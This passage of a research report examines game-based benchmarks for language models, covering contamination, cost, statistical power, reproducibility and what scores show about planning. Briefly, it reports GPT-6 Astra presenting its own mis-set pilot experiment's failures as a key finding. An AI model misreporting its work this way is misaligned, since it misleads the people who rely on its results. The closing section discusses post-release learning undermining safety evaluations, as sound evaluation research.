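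Such an estimate needs a lot of data. With 50 model runs and 200 human runs for each type of character, and a different person playing each human run, the 95% range around the estimate of 3 would be about 1.1 to 8. The estimate also depends on several assumptions.

The method requires human players who know as little about the old content as about the new, and this condition is easy to break. In Epoch AI's win rates for GPT-6 Astra and top human players on the two Slay the Spire games, the top players know the original extremely well, which widens the gap between their own win rates on the two games. Dividing by that gap gives a factor of only about 1.3, which understates how much knowing the original helped Astra.

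The difference in difficulty must also be the same for the model as for people. If the new characters require something that models are bad at, such as tracking when an effect takes place, a missing skill will look like missing knowledge. A program that learned the game from scratch, like those of Chen and Xie, could serve as another comparison. Finally, the new content must be new to the model, which rules out web access and any game released before the model's training ended.

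Even when all of this holds, the method can't detect knowledge that helps equally with old and new content. General experience of card games raises both of the model's win rates, so its effect cancels out when they are compared. The method therefore estimates what the model knows specifically about the old characters, and genre knowledge remains part of the model's score.

### Should genre knowledge count?

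Some researchers would also like to remove genre knowledge. They worry that a model that has practised on thousands of similar games may do well on a hidden one without being good at anything unfamiliar, which ARC Prize calls domain-specific overfitting. Lumine 2's training recordings total 10,000 hours, more than a year of continuous play.

The opposing view is that generalization means applying old knowledge to new situations, as people do all the time. In the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, players who lost all the visual clues took about 11 times as long, and their movements became almost random. The human baselines in these tests already reflect a lifetime of experience with objects, pictures and other games. Denying this knowledge only to models would make the comparison unfair, and denying it to people as well would make the test nearly unplayable.

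The second view is more convincing for predicting how well a system will handle the next new game, since most new games resemble old ones. The first matters more when someone uses a score to argue that one model adapts better than another, because the higher score may only reflect more practice on similar games.

Games that break a convention, such as the ones in Learn2Play Bench with counterintuitive rules, can help distinguish the two. Dubey and colleagues built a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards in hidden places. All 30 people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A player that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. People rely on genre knowledge even when it lowers their score, so a model that makes the same mistake once is not doing worse than a person.

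A more revealing measure is how quickly a player drops an assumption after it fails. People who saw misleading pictures in the platform game died about 14 times on average but finished in 6.1 minutes, less than two minutes slower than people who saw plain blocks. Testers could run a language model through the same versions and see whether the same changes slow it down. Dubey and colleagues put their games online, which makes this easy, but the games have been public since 2018 and the paper explains how each version misleads the player, so testers would need to build new versions for the result to mean much.

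## What do these tests cost, and can others repeat them?

The cost of a fair test includes designing a new game, having the model play it, usually many times, and having people play it as a comparison. Published costs for testing language models on new games range from $100 to about $48,000.

### Paying for the model

ARC Prize published the cost of running GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. The table covers the four higher levels of reasoning effort.

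| Reasoning effort | Cost with the standard harness | Cost with the provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The total cost falls when Astra does more reasoning, because it solves the games in fewer moves and so the harness sends fewer requests. An agent that hasn't worked out the game keeps adding to the cost until it finishes the level or reaches the limit of five times the human number of actions. The most expensive run in the table cost about $874 per game and the cheapest about $315.

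Slay the Spire 2 costs much less per run. The five runs in the March trial cost $100, or $20 each. Chen and Xie spent about $70 an hour to have Astra play eight games at once, and a typical game took 2.2 hours, so each cost about $19. Astra got much further into the game than the March runs did.

The harness also affects the cost. Cheng and colleagues compared their agent, which writes a fresh prompt for each decision, with two open-source agents that resend a growing conversation with each request. In the worst run, a single request reached about 500,000 tokens, while the fresh prompts had a median of about 5,000. The open-source agents used 66 to 90 times as many tokens per point of score as Cheng and colleagues' agent, not counting text the provider had stored from earlier requests. The comparison is inexact because Cheng and colleagues estimated their own agent's usage, and it often plans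 several moves per request. Counting a full request for each of its moves still leaves a sevenfold gap.

The cost of some studies can't be given in dollars. Rodionov ran the agents in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* on subscription accounts, which don't charge per request. Providers discount text they have recently processed, and in early trials pay-per-use accounts got that discount much less often, so a simple conversion from tokens to dollars would have been misleading.

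Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. At that rate, Astra's $17,332 result would cost $1,700 to $3,500 a year later. Their data cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, so games may differ. Falling prices also help less when testers want the newest models, as they usually do.

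### Making games and paying people

For *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize paid its testers $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. If each of the 486 people came once, the fees total between $56,000 and $68,000, and bonuses for the 2,893 attempts were at most about $14,500. Together, that is roughly $410 to $610 for each of the 135 games in the final benchmark, not counting the designers' salaries or the testing centre. The bonus also led some participants to abandon harder games to get through more of the easy ones, and ARC Prize excluded their sessions.

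According to *VISTA* (2026), AI GameStore's human baseline came from 106 people recruited online who each played ten games for two minutes, or about 35 hours of play in total, compared with 428 for ARC-AGI-3. But the median successful attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game took 8.1 minutes, so a two-minute limit mostly measures how quickly people get started.

Models can now write games cheaply. The 126 usable games that o1 produced for Verma and colleagues cost about $9 each. A METR researcher gave Claude Opus 4.6 a budget of 60 million tokens to program simplified versions of Balatro and Slay the Spire, about as many tokens as Astra used across 11 losing runs in Chen and Xie's test. The researcher played each game for about two hours and found both mostly playable, though many features were missing or broken. As games become cheaper to write, a larger share of the expense will come from people checking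 them.

### How many runs a fair comparison needs

Luck affects every run of Slay the Spire 2, so a handful of runs gives only a rough idea of a model's strength. The usual formula for the number of runs needed to measure a win rate is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected win rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value that gives 95% confidence. Ou and Chen report win rates of up to 20% at the original game's hardest setting. Measuring a rate of 20% to within 5 points takes 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05², or about 246 runs.

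The median run in Cheng and colleagues' study lasted 80 minutes, so 246 runs would take about 330 hours, or two weeks of continuous play. Running games in parallel would take less time but cost the same, about $4,700 at Chen and Xie's cost per game. Halving the margin of error would quadruple both the total playing time and the cost. Comparing two models is harder because both results are uncertain. With 246 runs each and win rates near 20%, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points.

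Published tests of language models fall well short of this. The first two rows in the table are from the easiest difficulty and the others from the hardest.

| Player | Runs | Win rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' agent, no summaries or skills | 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| The same agent with skills | 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, tested by Chen and Xie | 11 | 0% | 0–24% |
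| Chen and Xie's trained program, Ironclad | 2,560 | 15.6% | 14.2–17.0% |

Even a test of a thousand games can give a misleading result. After extra training, Chen and Xie's program for playing the Regent won 148 of 1,024 test games, up from 118. On 2,048 new games, the old version won 251 and the new one 252. The researchers had tried the same extra training on several characters, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to improve by chance.

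A sequential test can reduce the number of runs needed. It checks results as they come in and stops once they clearly favour one of two hypotheses. Chen and Xie had planned 25 games for Astra but switched to this method because of the cost. Their hypotheses were win rates of 34.7%, close to Epoch AI's figure for Astra, and 10%. Ten losses in a row would happen about 1.4% of the time at the higher rate and 35% of the time at the lower one, so ten losses were enough to stop. They counted games in the order they had started, because losing runs end sooner and would otherwise have dominated the early results. The test gives strong evidence against a 34.7% win rate under their conditions, but it doesn't measure Astra's actual win rate.

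Another method is to have both players use the same seeds, so that neither gets easier runs. In Chen and Xie's comparison of two versions of their Ironclad program, this gave about as much precision as playing a third more games on separate seeds. The gain would probably be smaller for two unrelated models, which are less likely to win the same runs.

Tests of learning from practice need even more play. In EBR-bench, an agent carries its notes through ten playthroughs, so all ten count as a single run. Epoch AI described its July estimates for this benchmark as noisy.

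### Programs trained only for this game

Chen and Xie could run 12,800 test games because their program is small and fast. It is a neural network with 6.6 million parameters that scores every legal move based on the cards, enemies and relics. It plays the highest-scoring move without searching ahead. A decision takes 21 to 27 milliseconds on one processor core, compared with a median of 13.7 seconds for Astra. A winning game takes about 30 seconds on two cores, so all 12,800 games would take at most about 107 hours.

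The program learned by making about 1 billion to 1.8 billion decisions with each character. Half of its practice games started partway through a run, and it practiced more at the stages where it lost most often. It won 8% of its test games at the hardest difficulty, averaged over five characters.

Chen and colleagues later did much better with a similar approach. Their six networks won 62% to 77% of runs at the same difficulty, on newer versions of the game, after 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions each. Training took 25 days in total, mostly on a single gaming graphics card per character. Both programs have played far more Slay the Spire 2 than any person could, so their win rates don't measure how an agent copes with an unfamiliar game. They do show how precisely researchers can measure skill when runs cost almost nothing.

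Both teams can also replay any run exactly. They run the game's own code without its graphics, and the game version, the seed and the list of chosen moves are enough to recreate a run. Chen and Xie replayed the 23 games that Astra and DeepSeek had finished and got the recorded outcome every time. A replay confirms what happened in a run, but it can't show that the model would choose the same moves again.

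A test without graphics could still differ from the real game. To check, Chen and colleagues had their networks play 866 runs of the released game on a live stream. The networks won 645, close to the 642.5 predicted from the earlier tests. The developer of another program, Spire Mentor, reported an average win rate of 14.0%, but Chen and Xie measured 8.8% when they ran it in their own software. The developer's version of the game had a bug that gave players rewards between the two final bosses, and Chen and Xie's set-up also differed in several small ways.

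Repeating the training is harder than repeating the test. Chen and Xie trained a program for the Silent three times with the same method, changing only the random starting values. The three programs won 114, 28 and 29 of the same 1,024 games.

### What changes between one test and the next

Commercial games keep changing. Slay the Spire 2's first major update combined a month of changes to progression, the in-game economy and other core systems, according to GosuGamers. A smaller patch was released between two of Cheng and colleagues' batches, so their agent and its competitors played slightly different versions.

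The effect of a patch is hard to predict. Players who uploaded their Necrobinder runs won 16.4% of them on one version and 11.5% on a later one, though different people may have been playing. Chen and colleagues' network for the Defect won 76.7% of its runs on the earlier version and 76.9% on the later one, without retraining. Researchers can only measure a patch's effect by testing the same player on both versions.

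Copyright prevents researchers from sharing the version they used. Chen and Xie published their code but no game files, so anyone repeating their work needs a copy of the game. Their software checks that copy with hashes, which are short codes that are computed from a file and change if the file does. They also left out the text descriptions that Astra saw, because these contain the game's own writing, but replaying a run regenerates them. Epoch AI doesn't distribute the material for Earthborne Rangers either.

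Tests on real-time games are also harder to repeat because the results depend on the speed of the computer and the network. In the GVGAI competition, a program that took 45 milliseconds to choose a move lost its turn, so the same program could do worse on a slower machine. A recording of a real-time game also has to include the exact timing of every action. Slay the Spire 2 and ARC-AGI-3 avoid these problems because they wait for the player to act.

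The models change as well. Two of the four models in ARC Prize's launch results were a preview and a beta version, and Cheng and colleagues' main agent used a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a company withdraws one of these models, nobody else can rerun the test on it. Models with downloadable weights don't have this problem. Chen and Xie, for example, ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on their own hardware.

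Benchmark developers sometimes change the rules too. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes how ARC Prize revised ARC-AGI-3 on 14 April 2026, three weeks after its launch. ARC Prize switched the human baseline to the median player, raised the cap on a level's score and replaced 15 public games with new versions. The total human baseline for those games rose from 9,215 actions to 10,253. Baselines rose by 20% overall in eleven of the games and fell by 22% in two.

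The formula squares the ratio of human to agent actions, so changes to the baseline have a large effect on scores. An agent that takes 30 actions on a level with a baseline of 20 scores 44%. If the baseline rises to 24, the same 30 actions score 64%. *Workspace Optimization* therefore identifies each game by its hash as well as its name.

This matters whenever researchers reuse old results to save money. In *Memento 3* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on the public games, and the paper compares it with five other systems using their official ARC Prize scorecards. The scorecards count every system's actions in the same way, but the comparison is fair only if the systems played the same versions of the games. Epoch AI has also revised EBR-bench since July, adding the card ban and a better strategy guide, so its early scores are not directly comparable with later ones.

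### Secrecy and checking

Keeping games hidden prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test. Outside researchers can't look for bugs in ARC Prize's 110 hidden games, judge how original they are or confirm a reported score.

Benchmarks of all kinds often lack the information needed to check them. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four.

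One partial remedy is to release hidden games after retiring them, as the GVGAI organizers did after each edition. ARC Prize could do this with the semi-private set. Several models now score above 97% on it, so it no longer distinguishes the strongest models, though it still separates weaker ones. Publishing a hash of each game at the start would let outsiders confirm later that nobody had altered it.

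Games with random content offer a cheaper solution, since testers need to hide only the seeds, and only until the test is over. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 new seeds after making all their choices about the networks. Without search, the networks they retested had win rates within two points of the earlier ones. For the Fool, the gain from search fell from 5.8 points to 4.2, possibly because they had chosen the search settings using the earlier seeds. But keeping the seeds secret doesn't hide the game itself, so a model may still have learned its cards and strategies in training.

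Publishing complete records helps others check a result without paying to repeat it. Even the $100 trial, *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, has public code and video recordings. Cheng and colleagues also released the game versions and frozen copies of the agent's memory with their runs, so others can recalculate their results or add a new condition. This works best for public games, since a complete record of a hidden game would reveal its contents.

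Someone other than the model's developer can run the test on hidden games. ARC Prize does this for its official leaderboard, which stops companies from reporting only their best runs. It doesn't verify the scores on its community leaderboard, which developers report themselves. Winners of its Kaggle competition must publish their code to collect prize money, so others can inspect the winning systems and run them on the public games.

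An independent administrator can still make mistakes that outsiders can't see. A second organization with access to the hidden games could rerun a sample of the results. ARC Prize already shares its private set with a few partners, so this wouldn't require showing the games to anyone new.

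## What does a score on a new game show about planning and generalization?

Researchers test models on new games partly because they hope the scores will predict how well models do other work, such as running a long project or learning an unfamiliar job. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, gave an influential account of what a test needs to support such a prediction. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Being very good at one game therefore doesn't count for much, because a system can reach that level with very little ability to learn.

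### How practice buys skill

Chollet argues that engineers can make a program skilled by writing expert knowledge into it, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by giving it unlimited practice. For example, a program could store millions of situations with a good action for each, and respond to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar one. With enough practice data it would play almost any video game well, but this would not make it any better at a different game.

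Amber Eye, which plays the original Slay the Spire, shows how well a program can play after enough practice. 8e9f reports in *Amber Eye* that it won 90 of 100 runs with the Ironclad at the hardest setting, where top human players win an estimated 85%. It started with almost no knowledge of the game and played about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer. A person playing ten runs a day would need about 3,800 years to play that many. Chen and colleagues showed with their programs for Slay the Spire 2 that the same method works on a new release.

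Chollet's definition discounts skill of this kind. In outline, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are how much of a solution the system already knows at the start. Experience is the relevant information it receives that is new to it. Generalization difficulty reflects how far the test goes beyond what the system and its developers could prepare for.

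Suppose that the shortest program that plays a game well is 1,000 bits long and a player already knows 600 of them, so its priors are 0.6. If the player learns the other 400 bits as soon as the game reveals them, its experience is 0.4 and the denominator is 1. If it has to see the same information three times, its experience is 1.2, the denominator is 1.8, and its score is 44% lower. If its developers had trained it on the same situations in advance, the generalization difficulty would be close to zero, and so would its score, however well it played.

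Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, and Chollet accepts that measuring prior knowledge in full is impractical. He suggests instead comparing how much experience systems with similar prior knowledge need to reach a fixed level of skill. The ARC-AGI-3 score works much like this, since it compares the number of actions taken to finish a level. But it counts only experience inside the game, not any practice on similar games during training.

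Chollet also asks that a test of general ability:

- use tasks that neither the system nor its developers know in advance
- leave no way to practise for it, for instance by generating endless similar tasks
- state what prior knowledge it assumes
- give the same result when other researchers repeat it
- come with statistical evidence that success on it goes with success at real tasks

ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are new to developers, but a company can still generate practice games in the same format. Unseen levels of a familiar game are a weaker test. Chollet counts them as only local generalization because they come from the same source as the training levels. Very few game tests come with evidence about how scores relate to performance on real tasks.

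Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether efficiency in acquiring skills is all that people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence. An employer may care more about what a model can already do than about how quickly it learned. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal.

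### Why game scores might not carry over

Chollet's main objection to game scores is that a high score is evidence of general ability in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, and we can expect that person to learn other things. In the 1970s, many researchers assumed that a program would also need general abilities, such as planning and learning, to become a chess champion. Deep Blue won without them, and what its engineers learned was of little use outside similar board games.

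The same thing happened later with video games. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, in a restricted version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

This objection is weaker for today's language models. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra for many tasks, including writing code and answering questions, so its scores don't come from a program that can only play one game. But OpenAI may have trained it on similar games, in which case its score would overstate how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

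Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why benchmark scores in general overstate how well models do useful work. Designers often calibrate tests against earlier models instead of people, they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train for the test. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the calibration problem because it has a human baseline. But easy grading is one of the main reasons researchers use games, so every game test leaves out work whose quality is hard to judge.

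### The abilities a score mixes together

ARC Prize lists four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning and carrying out a route to it. Most games also require perception and memory. A single score doesn't show which of these abilities failed, but researchers can handle one of them for the system and see whether the score changes.

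*lmgame-Bench* tests models with and without help in perception and memory. In Sokoban, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 1.3 without help and 1.3 with a memory of past moves, but 5.3 when it got the positions of the boxes and walls as text, so most of its trouble was with reading the screen. In 2048, memory mattered more. GPT-4o scored 70.4 without help, 73.3 with the board as text and 107.0 with memory. Random play scored 100.4, so GPT-4o did worse than chance without memory.

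Giving a model the rules tests whether it can use them, separately from whether it can discover them. The models that played Slay the Spire 2 in March had a description of Osty on every turn and still ignored it, so discovering the rule was not their main problem. Agents in Learn2Play Bench's Haunted Inn worked out the rules but failed to plan around them. The best comparison for memory is between GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same ARC-AGI-3 games with different harnesses.

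Exploration is harder to add through a harness. After seeing models repeat the same strategies in Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI built an alternative harness in which a head agent can send up to four subagents to play games at the same time. Any higher scores with this harness could come from wider exploration or from each agent having less to remember.

When models play Slay the Spire from the screen, their scores also depend on how well they use a computer. Mantell and Stewart point out that a model in SpireClimb has to click the right things and play for long stretches without help, and they suggest that success may carry over to other computer-based work. A model could lose a run because of a bad card choice or a misplaced click, and we can't tell which from the win rate alone.

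### Which tests require long-horizon planning

| Test | Does the player get the rules? | Does it get a simulator? | Length of a run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford general game playing | Yes, in a formal language | It can build one from the rules | One board game | Points for the final result |
| GVGAI planning track | No | Yes | One level, 40 milliseconds per move | Mainly wins |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No | No | About seven levels | Actions per level, compared with people |
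| Learn2Play Bench | No | No | Five or ten attempts at one game | Share of a reference score, and gain with practice |
| EBR-bench | Yes | No | Ten playthroughs of two to four hours each for an experienced person | Objectives out of 21, better of the last two playthroughs |
| SpireClimb | Yes, including a wiki | No | Several hundred decisions | Share of runs won |

A long run doesn't always require long-term planning. An ARC-AGI-3 game has several levels, but finishing each one confirms that the agent's plan worked, and the agent never has to go back. Lessons from early levels help later, but few moves have consequences beyond the current level. ARC-AGI-3 therefore mainly tests how well an agent works out rules and makes fairly short plans.

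Slay the Spire has a much longer horizon, because a card chosen on the second floor can decide a fight on the fiftieth. In Earthborne Rangers, the deck a player builds at the start affects the whole playthrough, which lasts nearly 40 rounds for a model that manages 7.7 rounds a day, and notes from an early playthrough may not help until the scored ones, many hours of play later.

The scoring rule can reduce how far ahead a player must plan to score well. The *lmgame-Bench* preprint distinguishes rewards for progress, such as how far Mario has travelled, from rewards that depend on the final outcome. In Sokoban, moving a box onto its target may be a mistake, because the player may have to move it again to get another box past. A score that counts each box as progress would reward that mistake. For the same reason, the average floor reached in Slay the Spire is a worse measure of planning than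 the win rate, although it varies less from run to run.

When a program has a simulator or complete formal rules, planning is largely search. The score then depends on the search method and computing time as well as on any understanding of the game, so GVGAI results provide little evidence of how a language model would plan.

Winning a game with a long horizon doesn't prove that the player planned. Chen and Xie's programs choose each move in Slay the Spire 2 without searching ahead, and they still win some runs at the hardest setting. After more than a billion practice decisions, a program can learn which cards tend to lead to wins without working out why. A win is much better evidence of planning when the player has had little practice, as Chollet's account would suggest. Among the tests in the table, SpireClimb and EBR-bench come closest to this condition, since both have long horizons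 and use models that probably haven't played millions of games. Both let models read a lot before they start, so they are weaker tests of whether a model can discover rules.

### Reading a low score

A low score can come from poor visual perception, a bad harness or a tight step limit, so it shows what a model achieved in a particular set-up rather than the most it can do. The gap can be large, as when GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to about 99%.

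In July 2026, Epoch AI researchers discussing the flat scores on EBR-bench thought that focused training would probably improve performance on Earthborne Rangers and similar games, and that AI companies had not made this a priority. From this they concluded that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". They also concluded that letting a model compute more while it plays doesn't overcome every weakness.

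The scores were low only compared with an expert's 20 objectives. The researchers guessed that a newcomer would score between 0 and 8 on a first playthrough and expected models to beat many newcomers at that stage. So the main evidence that models were bad at an unfamiliar game was that they failed to improve.

Since then, the best models have passed the median human player and begun to improve with practice, but this doesn't settle the broader conclusion. Models may have become better at learning in general, or companies may have trained them on more tasks like this one. If the second explanation is right, the new scores fit the July conclusion, because models would still depend on their training.

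Epoch AI acknowledged in July that billions of dollars' worth of training data had made it hard to tell what models have and haven't seen. It later observed that more capable models take better notes, which suggests general improvement, since note-taking helps with almost any long task. However, companies may have trained models specifically to take notes. The most useful new evidence would be learning scores for the same models on several games that differ in how familiar they are.

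### Reading a high score

A high score on a hidden game shows that the model and its harness can play at least that well. ARC Prize designed its tests to measure the remaining gap between current AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's 99.9% closes the gap that ARC-AGI-3 measures, but not necessarily the whole gap to AGI. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that ARC Prize called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

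Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work offer a check on game scores. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model had roughly the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt, with no human help. Graders counted how many of the requirements for an employee's work each result met. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%, about seven weeks after Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3.

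Hong and colleagues report that the organization would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it, and that models may have met mostly the easier requirements. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that the work was nearly good enough. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

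Newer models did not change this conclusion. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

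There were no passes partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The set therefore leans toward work that models can't yet do, and it comes from a single research organization.

With that caveat, the comparison shows that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't enough for this kind of work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the games with OpenAI's memory features and failed every task. The comparison doesn't show that the games are irrelevant to work, or which ability the models lack, because the two tests differ in too many ways. An ARC-AGI-3 agent sees the result of every move, so a wrong theory soon leads to a wrong prediction. In the pilot experiment, Astra got no sign that its interpretation was wrong and had no second attempt. Some requirements, such as matching a house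 style in graphics, have no equivalent in the games.

A saturated test also can't rank the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra narrowly beats Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3 when both use their developers' memory features, but trails it by 17 points on Epoch AI's work tasks. Fable also leads on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which makes the test harder and leaves more room for differences. With only two models, however, the harder game test and the work test would agree on the order half the time by chance.

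### Do game scores track other tests?

*lmgame-Bench* compares eight models' results on its games with their results on 20 other benchmarks. Models that did well at Sokoban also tended to do well in mathematics and coding. Results on Tetris and 2048 correlated with results on pattern puzzles, Candy Crush with coding, and the courtroom game Ace Attorney with a language test.

These links are plausible, but the evidence is weak. Five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 correlations, so about five would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Stronger models also tend to be better at everything, which produces positive correlations even between unrelated skills. The team also predicted each game's ranking from five kinds of ability, with correlations from 0.25 for 2048 to 0.93 for Sokoban. But an ordinary regression with five predictors and eight models reaches an average correlation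 of about 0.85 on random data. The team's weights are all zero or positive, which lowers that figure somewhat, but three of the four good fits are still close to it.

Researchers examined the connection more directly by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a simplified version of either Sokoban or Tetris and giving it other tests before and after.

| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
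|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban on a larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris with one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (simulated online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

The team takes the gains in Blocksworld and WebShop as a sign that planning skills carried over. But in Blocksworld, the model improved a great deal on the 2D version and hardly at all on the text version, so it may mainly have learned to read grids. The WebShop gains are harder to explain by grid reading, though practice at any task with many turns might have produced them. The model didn't improve at mathematics, and it got worse at database queries.

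No comparable study covers the models of late 2026, but Epoch AI plots EBR-bench scores against the Epoch Capabilities Index, its combined measure of many benchmarks, to show which models play better or worse than their general ability implies. MindStudio reports that Astra scored 57.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.3% on Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line tasks. Astra's lead of about 21 points there is much smaller than its lead of about 55 points on the games in ARC-AGI-3, measured with the standard harness.

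### Learning after release

Epoch AI gives a safety reason for measuring how models learn games. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, but a model that keeps learning while in use could acquire such abilities afterwards. A reassuring result before release would then be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

The argument depends on whether learning a game resembles learning something dangerous. Epoch AI considers games a reasonable proxy because figuring something out from scratch is much the same activity in a game, a new job or a scientific problem. It has not tested this, and results from its own workplace suggest that models do worse without the quick, reliable feedback that games give. Some dangerous work, such as breaking into a computer system, also gives clear feedback, so the concern is stronger there than for work with slow or ambiguous results.

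The gains measured so far at Earthborne Rangers are modest. In Epoch AI's runs before late September, extending practice from 10 playthroughs to 18 had little effect. A new copy of an agent starts without what the first one learned unless someone gives it the first one's notes, which are easy to copy.

Testers could let a model practise before they judge it. EBR-bench already does this when it compares a run of ten playthroughs with a run of two. The same comparison on a hacking test would show how much a first attempt understates what the model can do after a few days of work, but it would require several times as much testing.
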